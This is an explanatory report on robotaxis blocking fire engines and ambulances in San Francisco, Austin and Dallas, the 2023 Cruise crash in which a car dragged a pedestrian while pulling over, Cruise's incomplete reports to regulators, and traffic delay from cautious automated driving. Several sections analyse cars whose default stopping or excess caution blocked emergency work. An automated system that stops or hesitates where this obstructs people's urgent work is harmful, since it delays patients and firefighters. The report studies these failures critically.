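In the early hours of 5 April 2022, a San Francisco fire engine on its way to a fire came up behind a bin lorry. The crew would normally have driven round it, but a Cruise car with nobody in the driver's seat came the other way and stopped beside the lorry. The engine was stuck until the lorry's driver ran back and moved it. This is the earliest report in the San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence* file, which runs to August 2023.

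Mission Local (2023) gave the number of reports as 55 by 8 August 2023. Later that month, the San Francisco Fire Department cited more than 70, according to The New York Times' *Driverless Taxis Blocked Ambulance in Fatal Accident, San Francisco Fire Dept. Says* (2023).

These totals don't show how many engines a robotaxi blocked. *Safety Issues Regarding Driverless AV Interactions with First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023), a presentation by the fire chief and other city officials, sorts the reports into five types. Two cover robotaxis that stopped, either on a crew's route to an emergency or outside a fire station. The other three cover driving, such as near misses with firefighters. Some reports describe training drills or crews on their way home, and several incidents appear twice because officers filed them again on a new form.

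Fire officials told each other in notes on the forms that crews were not reporting many other incidents, and Mission Local quoted one note that called the problem a "daily occurrence". Managers were also pressing crews to report more, so the rise during 2023 reflects both more incidents and better reporting.

The entries below, all from 2023, show how much the encounters varied.

| Date | What happened | How long | How it ended |
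|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March | A Waymo turned across a fire officer's path and stopped | About 1 minute | The car pulled over by itself |
| 5 June | A Waymo shut an engine in its station during a call about someone short of breath | Over 2 minutes | The car moved while a remote worker was trying to override it |
| 7 June | A Waymo shut the same engine in during another medical call | Over 8 minutes | The car moved after a switch to manual mode |
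| 15 June | A Waymo stopped in a narrow street ahead of a rescue squad | About 4 minutes | The squad reversed out and took another street |
| 15 July | A Cruise car blocked an ambulance and a ladder truck | About 10 minutes | The car parked itself |
| 5 August | A Waymo stopped between a burning car and the fire engine | Not recorded | Firefighters moved it in manual mode |
| 21 August | A Cruise car drove over a hose, then blocked a side street | About 45 minutes | A Cruise technician came to remove it |

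In May 2023, a Waymo worker told a fire officer that neither of them could move a car blocking a ladder truck. The truck drove round the block instead. By August, firefighters could switch a Waymo to manual mode and move it themselves. This is faster but takes a firefighter away from the fire.

The reports also describe problems other than delay. On 12 June a firefighter was guiding a fire engine backwards when a Cruise car drove towards a colleague. The firefighter looked away from the engine, which then hit a parked car. Kerr (2023) quotes the fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, as saying that crews can't watch a driverless car "when we've got ladders to throw".

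### How common is it?

Nobody has a proper rate for these incidents, but San Francisco's 2022 figures allow a rough estimate. SFCTA's *San Francisco's Experience with Driverless AVs* (2023) estimates that Cruise and Waymo drove 7 million miles in the city that year, about 0.2% of all traffic. The fire department's file has only three reports from 2022, or one for every 2.3 million miles. The true rate was almost certainly higher, because crews were not yet in the habit of reporting.

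The second denominator is the number of calls. If the department answered about 500 calls a day, close to the average it gave after the blackout, it would have answered about 110,000 between January and early August 2023. The roughly 50 written reports from that period work out to about one for every 2,200 calls. That seems high for a fleet that made up such a small share of traffic, but the file covers only driverless cars, so it can't show how often human drivers get in the way.

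### Why stopping is the wrong response at a fire

Stopping when in doubt is sensible on an empty road. At a fire, a needless stop does more harm with every minute, while the risk of rolling away at walking pace under an officer's direction is small.

Crews also need more space than a driver might expect. Firefighters pull ground ladders out of the back of the truck. On 15 August 2023, a Cruise car stopped about 6 feet behind a fire truck and kept the crew from removing its ladders for six minutes. The call turned out to be an overheated dryer. A month earlier, at a burning apartment building on Post Street, a Cruise car blocked both positions from which the crew could have raised its main ladder. The crew waited 30 seconds, then drove past and fought the fire without that ladder.

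In several reports, the emergency lights seem to have kept the car from moving. In May 2023 a driverless car stopped in front of a fire station and stayed there until the crew gave up and backed the engine inside. In August another left only after the crew had turned off all their lights. Stopping for flashing lights is a reasonable way to yield if the engine can pass, but if the car is in the only gap, it stays stopped for the lights and the engine can't get through.

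A human driver in that position would look for instructions from police or parking officers, whose hand signals override traffic lights and lane markings. Nicholson and colleagues argue that eye contact, gestures and a few words on the spot are much faster than a conversation with remote staff. An officer directing traffic in a junction also can't safely leave it to talk to those staff through the car's window.

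Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, sort such incidents by the part of the driving system that fell short:

- **Perception** covers failures to recognise what is going on, such as an emergency scene or an officer's authority.
- **Planning** covers poor choices about what to do, such as stopping where the car blocks the road.
- **Control** covers cases where the car can't carry out a suitable movement or people can't get it to. They put the 2023 mass stall of Cruise cars in North Beach here.

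Many incidents get two labels. The taxonomy is useful because different types of failure need different remedies. For example, better cameras won't help a car that has recognised a fire engine and stopped in front of it.

The analysis by Tandon and colleagues rests on 11 table entries selected from news reports, hearings and official documents, one of which concerns a food delivery robot. They call the sample small but hope it is representative. That is doubtful because dramatic incidents are more likely to become public. They also labeled the incidents without the cars' data, so the causes are partly guesses. And they use "minimal risk condition" for almost any cautious stop, which is much broader than the J3016 definition.

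One proposal is for cars to interpret gestures and spoken instructions. One system read traffic controllers' gestures correctly almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds, but the test was under controlled conditions, with a limited set of gestures and no smoke. Even at 97%, a car would get 20 gestures in a row right only a little over half the time, if its mistakes were independent. It would also have to determine whether the person waving had any authority.

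### The ambulance on Harrison Street

The most serious accusation in the San Francisco file concerns what happened after a car hit a pedestrian near 7th and Harrison Streets on the night of 14 August 2023. An ambulance crew wrote two reports about it.

According to the crew, a fire engine blocked the two left lanes of the four-lane, one-way street to shield the patient, and two Cruise cars were stopped in the two right lanes. Police tried and failed to take over the cars manually. Firefighters then had to find an officer to move a police car so the ambulance could leave. The patient died in hospital 20 to 30 minutes after arriving, and the crew wrote that the delay had "contributed to a poor patient outcome".

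Cruise denied it and showed The New York Times footage in which one of its cars appeared to leave before the crew had loaded the patient. The other car stayed in the right lane until after the patient's ambulance had gone, but other vehicles, including another ambulance, passed it on its right. The patient's ambulance passed it about 90 seconds after loading. According to TechSpot, Cruise said the first car left when the light turned green and the second had stopped to give way to the emergency crews.

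Nicholson replied that "seconds matter" and that the problem was getting to the patient. This complaint is separate from the one about leaving, so footage of the departure can't resolve it.

Nobody established how long the cars delayed the ambulance. A note on the first report says a manager was still trying to find out. If Cruise's footage is complete, the cars delayed its departure by at most about 90 seconds, and probably less, because the crew may have needed some of that time anyway. The patient already had the lowest possible score for consciousness and no pulse in the limbs.

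OECD's *Cruise Robotaxis Block Ambulance, Contributing to Pedestrian Death in San Francisco* (2023) treats the link to the death as established, but the AI Incident Database, which reprints The New York Times' article, notes in its heading that later reports cleared Cruise. The OECD entry is too confident, because the evidence shows only that the pedestrian died after a disputed delay of unknown length.

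### Austin and Dallas

On 1 March 2026, a gunman attacked a bar on West Sixth Street in Austin, Texas. Three people died and more than a dozen were injured. At about 2 a.m., a Waymo on its way to pick up a passenger stopped across the road in front of an ambulance heading to the scene.

An officer spoke to the company through the car's speakers, then got in and drove it to a nearby garage. The man who had apparently ordered the ride estimated that the car blocked emergency vehicles "for a couple of minutes", according to the Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian*. Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026) reports that police told a council committee that moving the car took a few minutes.

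Waymo told CBS News (*Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*) that the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way. Tandon and colleagues label the incident a failure of perception and planning. If Waymo is right, the car had recognised the ambulance but couldn't finish the U-turn in time.

The head of the local ambulance service said he didn't believe the car had affected any patient's outcome, because crews were on the scene within 57 seconds. That time is reassuring about the first crew, but it can't apply to the ambulance that waited for minutes. It isn't clear which patients that ambulance was going to, or why the car got stuck. Waymo gave city and state officials a confidential account and did not attend the council meeting. First responders said at the meeting that driverless cars had several times disregarded officers directing traffic.

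Much less is known about a second incident in Austin, on 14 September 2026, when an empty Waymo was in the way of a fire engine trying to turn into a hotel driveway with its lights flashing. A guest filmed it. AutoSpies describes the encounter as slow, and its headline credits a human supervisor with intervening, but it doesn't report how long the engine waited, what the emergency was, or whether the supervisor was there in person.

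After a fatal gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building in late May 2026, a deputy constable had to drive away an empty Waymo that was blocking crews, according to body-camera video described in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026). Shepardson wrote that the car had partly blocked the fire trucks' route. An officer also had to drive the car in the March incident.

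### How minutes become deaths

Cardiac arrest is the clearest case of harm from delay. American Heart Association guidelines have long used the rule of thumb that, for patients whose hearts a defibrillator can restart, each minute before the shock lowers the chance of survival by 7 to 10 percentage points without chest compressions and by 3 to 4 points with them.

Suppose a neighbour is giving a patient chest compressions, and the patient would have a 40% chance of surviving if the crew arrived on time. If a robotaxi delays the crew by two minutes, and the chance falls by 3.5 percentage points a minute, it drops to 33%. Without compressions, it would drop to about 23%.

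Among 100 such patients, all with a neighbour's help, 60 would die without the delay and 67 would die with it. The chance that the delay caused any one of those 67 deaths is therefore 7 in 67, or about 10%, and a doctor could not tell which seven it caused.

Most emergency calls are much less urgent. If one blocked call in 100 involved such a patient, and delays on the other calls did no harm, there would be about one extra death per 1,400 two-minute blockages. The chance of at least one such death in a log of 55 blockages would be about 4%. The lack of a proven death in San Francisco's file is therefore likely even if blockages are dangerous, and is little reassurance about a much larger fleet.

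This understates the harm, because injuries, strokes and fires also get worse with time. Nicholson and colleagues say a fire can double in size in a minute. At that rate, a fire would be 16 times as large after four minutes, although few fires would keep growing that fast for long.

### The regulator's letter

In a letter to developers of driverless cars on 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews, including cars that had blocked ambulances and firefighters or driven into active emergency scenes. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, called the inability to detect such scenes and respond properly a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that they are rare "edge cases".

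By borrowing this term from ISO 21448, NHTSA made it harder for a developer to answer that its car had worked as designed. But the letter calls for action without ordering a recall. It also gives no number of incidents and no limit on how long a car may block a crew, so developers can't tell from it what performance would be good enough.

NHTSA did not identify any incidents or the companies that received the letter, Shepardson reported. Waymo did not immediately comment, but it had said after the Austin shooting that it would improve its emergency procedures. NHTSA said it would meet developers by the end of July to hear their solutions, and threatened enforcement against any that failed to address significant safety concerns. The agency has also begun drafting safety guidance and performance standards for automated vehicles, according to its *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*.

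In a September 2023 letter, Reps. Kevin Mullin and Nancy Pelosi urged NHTSA to collect data on blocked lanes, vehicle retrievals and interference with emergency crews, according to Mullin's office (2023). Such data would have let the agency measure how common these incidents were.

San Francisco's agencies had asked the companies the same year to have their cars avoid active emergency scenes, stay further from crews, leave faster, obey human traffic control and let firefighters move them, according to SFCTA. The city also began sending the companies the locations of active fires and how far away to stay.

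Texas has since adopted rules that require emergency response plans (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). In September, Austin's crews trained to handle Tesla's new Cybercab (Leh, *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches*, 2026). Tesla designed the Cybercab without a steering wheel or pedals, so an officer could not drive it away the way the officer on West Sixth Street did.

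## Can pulling over do more harm than stopping at once?

Moving a stopped robotaxi out of the way can injure someone, although emergency crews usually want it moved. On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to study the technical causes of the incident and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to study Cruise's dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reports in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) but blacked out much of Exponent's section on how the car responds to collisions. Koopman (2024), an outside analysis, relies on the same two reports, so most of the detailed evidence comes from Cruise's own data.

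### The crash

The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light on Market Street. When the light changed, both drove through the junction. On the far side, a woman was crossing the road against the pedestrian signal. She had cleared the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking, throwing her into the robotaxi's path, and then fled.

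| Time from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2.9 seconds before | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph. The robotaxi is travelling at 17.6 mph. |
| 1.17 seconds before | She comes off the Nissan. |
| 0.78 seconds before | She lands in the robotaxi's lane. |
| 0.3 seconds before | The robotaxi's software classifies her correctly for the last time. |
| 0.25 seconds before | The software starts to brake and steer right. |
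| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 1.78 seconds after | The robotaxi stops. |
| 1.83 seconds after | It sets off again to pull over, and reaches 7.7 mph. |
| 5.8 seconds after | The software detects a problem with a wheel and orders an immediate stop. |
| 8.8 seconds after | The robotaxi stops for good. |

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi had to begin braking 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane, to avoid hitting her. Exponent also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan struck her. These findings are hard to reconcile, because when the Nissan struck her, the robotaxi was roughly 23 metres from the point where it later hit her and needed less than 7 metres to stop.

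A human driver would probably have hit her too. Exponent allows two to three seconds for a driver to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and about another second for braking. Software can react much faster, but Cruise's didn't treat the first crash as a reason to brake. It was tracking the Nissan and the woman, but it planned the robotaxi's path without considering that the Nissan might hit her. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), also by Koopman, argues that the robotaxi had several ways to avoid the initial impact.

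### Why the car moved again

Cruise's cars had a collision detection system that estimated the severity of an impact, taking into account what the car had hit and which side had been struck. The system chose an emergency stop for more severe collisions and an "outermost lane stop" for milder ones, in which the car moved to the edge of the road to reach a minimal risk condition away from traffic. Most guidance on stopping places would also prefer the edge of the road to a live lane.

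The system used the tracked positions of nearby objects just before the impact to work out where it had occurred. By then the woman was lying on the road close to the front of the car, and the lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The tracking data placed her beside the car, so the system recorded a side impact and selected a pullover.

The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so it shouldn't have needed to move. But Cruise's map mislabeled the edge of that lane, and the software didn't accept the spot as a stopping place.

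Exponent calls the misjudged impact the root cause of the second movement and the map error a contributing factor. The software's trouble recognising the woman as a pedestrian did not contribute, because Cruise had designed the collision system to treat everything except vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable person. The robotaxi therefore responded as if it had hit a person, but it drove on because it had wrongly located that person at its side.

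Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the crash. The collision system worked as Cruise had built it, so its misjudgement was a functional insufficiency in ISO 21448 terms. The triggering condition was a person lying on the ground in front of the bumper.

### What finally stopped it

The software never identified that someone was under the car. It briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track them, although her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side throughout.

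Her body resisted the car's movement, and the left rear wheel began to turn at a different rate from the others. The difference built up until the car entered a "degraded state", Cruise's term for a car with a failure that affects how well it can drive. That state triggered an immediate stop, although the car's equipment was sound.

The car could have dragged the pedestrian much farther, because Cruise had programmed its cars to look for a place to pull over for up to 100 feet or one full block. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly told colleagues it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet, according to Quinn Emanuel.

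### Waiting for somebody to look

A fallback can only be as good as the system's estimate of its situation, and a crash damages that estimate. Whatever the car has hit may be too close for the sensors to detect, and the tracking data may no longer match where things are. A car can detect a broken camera and allow for it, but Cruise's car had the wrong position for the woman and no fault to indicate that the position was unreliable.

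Koopman suggests that a car that has hit a pedestrian should wait for remote staff to confirm that it may move. Cruise's car stopped for less than a tenth of a second before it moved again, which left no time for anyone to intervene. A person might well have seen the danger. According to notes from Cruise's internal review, one remote worker said you could "see and hear the bumps", and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them.

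Similarly, Exponent says that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and wouldn't have driven on without investigating.

In the earlier invented example of a car stopped in a motorway lane, a two-minute wait carried a 0.2% risk of being hit. Suppose a remote worker needs those two minutes to check the cameras. If driving off with somebody underneath does as much harm as being hit, the car should move before the check only when the chance that somebody is there is below 0.2%, or 1 in 500. Waiting is safer on a slow city street, so the chance would have to be even lower there. A car that has just hit something person-sized and lost track of it has no good basis for putting the chance that low.

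Waiting for remote staff caused long delays in the San Francisco blackout, but a rule that cars must wait for them after a crash would rarely apply. The October crash was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. But a rule that a car must never move after a collision would go too far, because a car that scrapes a kerb and stops on a railway crossing should move off the crossing.

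### What regulators saw

Cruise knew about the dragging within hours. At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, an engineer told colleagues that the car had apparently moved with the woman underneath, and more than 100 employees had heard about it before that day's main meetings with regulators. While preparing for one of those meetings, a company lawyer called the movement the "biggest issue".

Cruise's staff nevertheless decided not to raise it. They planned to play a 45-second video that showed everything, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions. The presenter's internet connection was poor, and the agencies did not all see the same footage.

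| Agency | What happened on 3 October | When it received or saw the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The video kept stalling, and the presenter paused it after the first impact and didn't resume | The same afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues driverless permits | Cruise says it played the full video. The DMV says the video ended at the first stop. | 13 October |
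| CPUC | Cruise says it offered the video by phone. The CPUC analyst denies this. | 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials | Cruise played the full video several times, and officials asked about the second movement | At the meeting |

Two Cruise employees recalled that somebody told the DMV the car had gone to a "minimal risk condition". Cruise's notes of the meeting don't include this. Even if somebody did use the term, officials would have learned very little from it, because it doesn't suggest that a person was under the car.

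Cruise also left the dragging out of its one-day and ten-day written reports to NHTSA, which requires a description of what happened after a crash. A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging had drafted the first report, and nobody checked the second. Cruise included it in the 30-day report after its majority owner, General Motors (GM), urged it to do so.

Cruise also kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately, even after its leaders knew otherwise. Fortune (2024), citing documents reviewed by Bloomberg, reported that Cruise's early messages told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman.

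Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, and found that the evidence didn't establish an intent to mislead regulators. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day, which supports that finding. But employees recalled a colleague's relief that the DMV hadn't noticed, and one remembered the phrase "we dodged a bullet".

The finding is also limited because Quinn Emanuel didn't interview any regulators. Stanford CIS points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report doesn't cover GM's internal discussions. Those discussions might have shown why GM wanted the 30-day report to mention the dragging when some of Cruise's lawyers thought that unnecessary.

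### What followed from the pullover, and what from the silence

Some of what happened next, most clearly the recall, would probably have followed however open Cruise had been. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 driverless systems, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* gives production dates for the software that span two years. The defect was that a car might pull over after a collision when it should stay still. Cruise said its software update would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. It had already sent the update to its supervised test fleet, according to a company statement reported by Autonomous Vehicle International.

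On 3 October, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The driverless cars stayed on the road for about three more weeks.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October into whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. NHTSA based it on two reported crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crossings, so the dragging was only one of its concerns. But the official who explained the decision to Cruise said many at the agency were worried that the car hadn't stayed stopped.

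The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October on two grounds. The car's behaviour had raised doubts about whether Cruise's vehicles could respond safely when a crash involved a pedestrian, and Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover at the meeting on 3 October. The first ground might have been enough for a suspension. But the DMV had asked for the full video two weeks before the suspension, and by mid-October its officials were telling Cruise that it had misled them, so the loss of trust probably made the suspension more likely.

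Cruise then paused driverless driving in every city where it operated. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that Vogt had resigned and that Cruise had dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff. Cruise attributed the nine dismissals to its deficient response to the crash.

Cruise's three penalties came to about $2.1 million and were for what it had told regulators, not for how the car had driven. Cruise first offered $75,000 to settle the CPUC's case, and the CPUC approved a $112,500 settlement in June 2024. That September, NHTSA announced a $1.5 million penalty over the incomplete crash reports. In November, Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000 under a deal that deferred prosecution. That admission went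 further than Quinn Emanuel's finding ten months earlier.

In December 2024 GM said it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business, and the driverless service never reopened. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The crash and Cruise's handling of it had already kept the driverless service shut for more than a year while Waymo continued to operate, but GM might have made the same decision without them.

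## How much traffic delay does cautious driving cause?

Crashes like the one on Market Street are rare, but a cautious car can delay other people on every trip. It follows at a longer distance than most drivers would, moves off slowly at lights and waits for a large gap before it turns. This delays the people behind by a second or two at a time, all day long. When a car stops and blocks a lane for minutes, it can hold up hundreds of vehicles. Most of the evidence on the small, steady delays comes from simulations, and most of the evidence on blocked lanes comes from city records and news reports.

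### What a longer gap costs

A lane's capacity is the number of vehicles that can pass a point in an hour. In a steady stream of traffic it depends on the speed and on the spacing, the distance from one front bumper to the next:

*capacity* = *speed* / *spacing*

*spacing* = *headway* × *speed* + *car length* + *standstill gap*

Suppose traffic moves at 13.4 m/s (30 mph) and each car takes up 7 metres, including its standstill gap (the distance drivers leave in a stationary queue). With a headway of 1.2 seconds, the spacing is 16.1 + 7 = 23.1 metres and the lane carries about 2,090 vehicles an hour. At 2.0 seconds, the spacing is 33.8 metres and the lane carries about 1,430.

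When only some of the cars are cautious, the average spacing determines the capacity.

| Share of cars with a 2.0-second headway | Average spacing | Vehicles an hour | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1 m | 2,090 | |
| 1 in 100 | 23.2 m | 2,080 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 24.2 m | 2,000 | 4% |
| Half | 28.4 m | 1,700 | 19% |
| All | 33.8 m | 1,430 | 32% |

Robotaxis made up 0.2% of San Francisco's traffic in 2022. The loss is below 0.1% at that share and below 1% at a 2% share.

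A loss of capacity delays people only when the road is nearly full. If 2,050 vehicles arrive in the peak hour, the lane with no cautious cars can carry them all, but the lane where one car in ten is cautious ends the hour with a queue of about 50 cars, and the last car waits about a minute and a half. If 1,500 vehicles arrive, neither lane has a queue.

Waiting for a gap works differently, because a little extra caution can lengthen the wait a lot. If vehicles on the main road pass at random at a rate of *q* per second, a driver who needs a gap of *t* seconds waits on average

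(*e*^(*q* × *t*) − 1) / *q* − *t*

seconds. With 600 vehicles an hour on the main road, a driver who accepts 5 seconds waits about 3 seconds and a car that insists on 7 waits about 6. With 1,200 vehicles an hour, the waits are about 8 and 21 seconds. Two more seconds of caution cost 3 seconds on the quieter road and 13 on the busier one, and everybody queuing behind the car shares the cost.

### What robotaxis do on real streets

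Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) report the most direct measurement in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* In January 2023 they filmed driverless robotaxis in Phoenix from a helicopter 500 feet up and timed how long after the car in front each vehicle left a green light. Robotaxis that followed a human driver left about 2 seconds later. An earlier study of three American junctions found that human drivers averaged 2.31 seconds for the second car in the queue, falling to 1.86 for the sixth. On this evidence, a robotaxi in the middle of a queue is no slower than a person.

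The sample includes only seven cases of a robotaxi following a human driver. The team also started counting at the second vehicle in each queue, so the figures can't show whether a robotaxi hesitates at the front.

Waymo's public recordings show slower starts than any that Zhang and colleagues timed in Phoenix. Most of the recordings date from before 2021, so the cars may have become less cautious since then, but Waymo also smooths the data before release, which could make starts look slower. Zhang and colleagues warn that models built on these recordings may understate how varied and abrupt real driving is.

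In recordings analysed by Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, human drivers left smaller gaps when cutting in ahead of a Waymo than ahead of another human driver. The median gap was 7.58 metres across 706 cut-ins ahead of a Waymo and 9.57 metres across 3,172 ahead of human drivers. The difference remained when they compared cases at similar speeds. After a cut-in, the Waymo typically slowed by 2.4 km/h, compared with 1.4 km/h for a human driver, and that slowdown passes to the vehicles behind.

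They also take less frequent cut-ins ahead of the Waymo as evidence that it kept a longer following gap. This evidence is weak, since each recording contains one Waymo and usually many other cars to cut in front of. *Modeling Headway in Heterogeneous and Mixed Traffic Flow* (2025) does not settle the question either. Headways vary more in the Waymo data and in similar data from Lyft than in three datasets of purely human traffic, but the analysis pools the automated cars with the human drivers around them.

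In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), passengers complained that robotaxis brake hard when other vehicles cut in and may drive another kilometre or so to make a legal U-turn. Such a detour delays the passenger much more than it delays other traffic.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, measured caution more systematically, but in a simulated town and with Autoware, an open-source Level 4 system that may lag behind commercial robotaxis. Compared with human drivers, Autoware was "ultra-conservative" whenever it followed a car at steady speed or slowed behind one. In 71% of tests at a pedestrian crossing, it waited several seconds after the person had crossed. It also crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver, and it hit the pedestrian in 79% of tests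 where someone crossed away from a marked crossing. Long gaps and slow starts delay traffic whether or not the system handles potentially fatal situations well.

### How small slowdowns grow

The way a cautious car reacts can cause a jam behind it, even when the gap it leaves ahead is harmless. Suppose a driver slows by 5 km/h and every car behind slows by 10% more than the one ahead, because each reacts a little late and then overcorrects. The twentieth follower slows by about 34 km/h. If every car slows by 10% less than the one ahead, the twentieth slows by about 0.6 km/h. Engineers call a line of cars string stable if disturbances shrink as they pass down it, and string unstable if they grow.

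Most of the road tests concern adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car ahead while a person supervises. This Level 1 or Level 2 feature has much simpler software than a robotaxi, but millions of people can buy it and researchers can test it. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, drove a 2015 luxury electric car behind another vehicle and fitted a mathematical model to its behaviour. The model was string unstable at both the shortest and the longest following setting. Some disturbances still faded in lines of moderate length, so even with an unstable system, a tap on the brakes does not always cause a jam.

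*openACC* (2020), a public collection of driving experiments with commercial adaptive cruise control systems, includes tests of several cars following one another in a line. In one campaign, the lead car's speed varied around its target, and the variations grew as they passed back through the line. At the shortest headway setting, the cars also left larger gaps while speeding up again than they had at the same speed while slowing down, so the lane carried fewer vehicles. This did not happen at the longest setting. Drivers who choose a short gap to save road space may therefore lose part of the benefit each time traffic slows.

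*Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) compares simulated fleets, one of human drivers and one with a commercial cruise control system. The cruise control fleet had larger swings in speed in all four scenarios. These swings were a bigger problem than its average speed, so a study that measured only average speed could miss the effect. The result comes from one calibrated system, though, and *Understanding Heterogeneity of Automated Vehicles and Its Traffic-level Impact* (2024) reports a benefit from adaptive cruise control. In its simulation, a 20-car line lost less throughput after a disturbance when more of the cars used adaptive cruise control. The results probably differ because the researchers modelled different cars and also modelled human drivers differently.

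One study summarised in *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that ordinary adaptive cruise control is unlikely to change road capacity much at the gaps drivers actually choose.

### What the simulations assume

Results from simulations of mixed traffic, with human drivers and automated cars on the same roads, range from a loss to a very large gain. Much of this variation comes from the gaps modellers assumed for the automated cars.

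*Exploring the impact of automated vehicles lane-changing behavior on urban network efficiency* (2023) simulated a city in which automated cars waited for larger gaps than people do before changing lanes. Delays rose with the share of automated cars but stayed modest. When all the cars were automated, travel time was up to 7.35% longer and average speed 6.19% lower. The simulation tested only the effect of lane changing, and the paper suggests that other studies found gains because automated cars also followed other cars more closely, which outweighed the delays from cautious lane changes.

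*The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (2026) models human drivers who take advantage of cautious automated cars. Drivers in the model will cut in front of an automated car if the gap is 12 metres but need 23 metres in front of another human driver. With half the cars automated, capacity falls from about 1,400 vehicles an hour to 1,300, a loss of 7%. Capacity exceeds its starting level only when more than 85% of cars are automated. The model may exaggerate the effect, because the median gaps in the Waymo recordings differed by 2 metres, compared with 11 in the model. The comparison is inexact, since the model uses the smallest gap drivers would accept and the recordings give the typical gap they took.

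*MIXSim* (2026), at the other extreme, simulated a grid of city streets. The total time that vehicles spent on the network fell 80%, from 2,115 vehicle-hours with human drivers to 421 with connected automated cars, which exchange data with one another. The model assumes that connected cars keep shorter time gaps than human drivers, so each additional one automatically raises capacity. The result shows how much time shorter gaps could save on a badly congested network, but it is not evidence that today's robotaxis follow that closely.

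### When automated cars smooth traffic

The capacity formula supports the claim that automated cars will relieve congestion, provided they follow more closely than human drivers do. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025) reviews an early project that estimated a 13% rise in traffic flow if 40% of cars used adaptive cruise control with a 1-second gap. At 30 m/s, again allowing 7 metres for the car and standstill gap, the formula gives the same 13% if human drivers keep a 1.5-second gap. It gives no increase if they already keep a 1-second gap.

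Closer following is therefore the first condition for automated cars to reduce delay. *Potentials and Implications of Dedicated Highway Lanes for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) found that reserving a motorway lane for automated cars cut travel times by 20% to 26% in a simulation, but those cars kept headways of 0.5 to 1 second. A robotaxi following that closely would have much less room to react to an unexpected stop ahead, so preventing jams this way could make driving less safe.

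Communication between cars can reduce that risk, because the following car is told when the one ahead brakes and doesn't have to detect it. The review of adaptive cruise control puts maximum capacity at about 4,000 vehicles an hour per lane if every car cooperates this way, which by the formula requires a headway of about 0.7 seconds at 30 m/s. In *Microsimulation of Energy and Flow Effects from Optimal Automated Driving* (2019), road capacity fell significantly in one set-up until connected automated cars were the majority, while connected cars with shorter headways increased it. The benefit depends on how many other cars can communicate, so the first cars with the technology gain little.

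Better control can help traffic even if cars don't communicate with each other. *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024) simulated a motorway with a slip road and let each car's time gap to the car ahead vary with conditions, whereas commercial systems hold it constant. More vehicles got through the merge. Researchers and road operators generally can't make this change to the cars people buy, because manufacturers keep the control software secret, according to *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control* (2026). A robotaxi company could make the change because it writes its own software, but it has little reason to, since most of the benefit goes to the drivers behind.

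### One stall of 20 minutes

A stalled car reduces road capacity much more than a cautious one, but only at one place and for a limited time. In an example with invented numbers, a street has two lanes in one direction. Each lane lets through one vehicle every 2 seconds while the light is green, which is half the time, so it can carry 900 vehicles an hour. In the busy period, 1,200 vehicles arrive each hour.

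If a robotaxi blocks one lane for 20 minutes on a street where 1,200 vehicles arrive each hour, the other lane can carry only 900 an hour. The queue therefore grows by 300 an hour and reaches 100 vehicles. After the robotaxi leaves, the street can carry 1,800 an hour again, so the queue shrinks by 600 an hour and clears in another 10 minutes. The queue averages 50 vehicles over those 30 minutes, so the total delay is 50 × 0.5 = 25 vehicle-hours, spread over about 600 vehicles. The longest delay for any one driver is 5 minutes.

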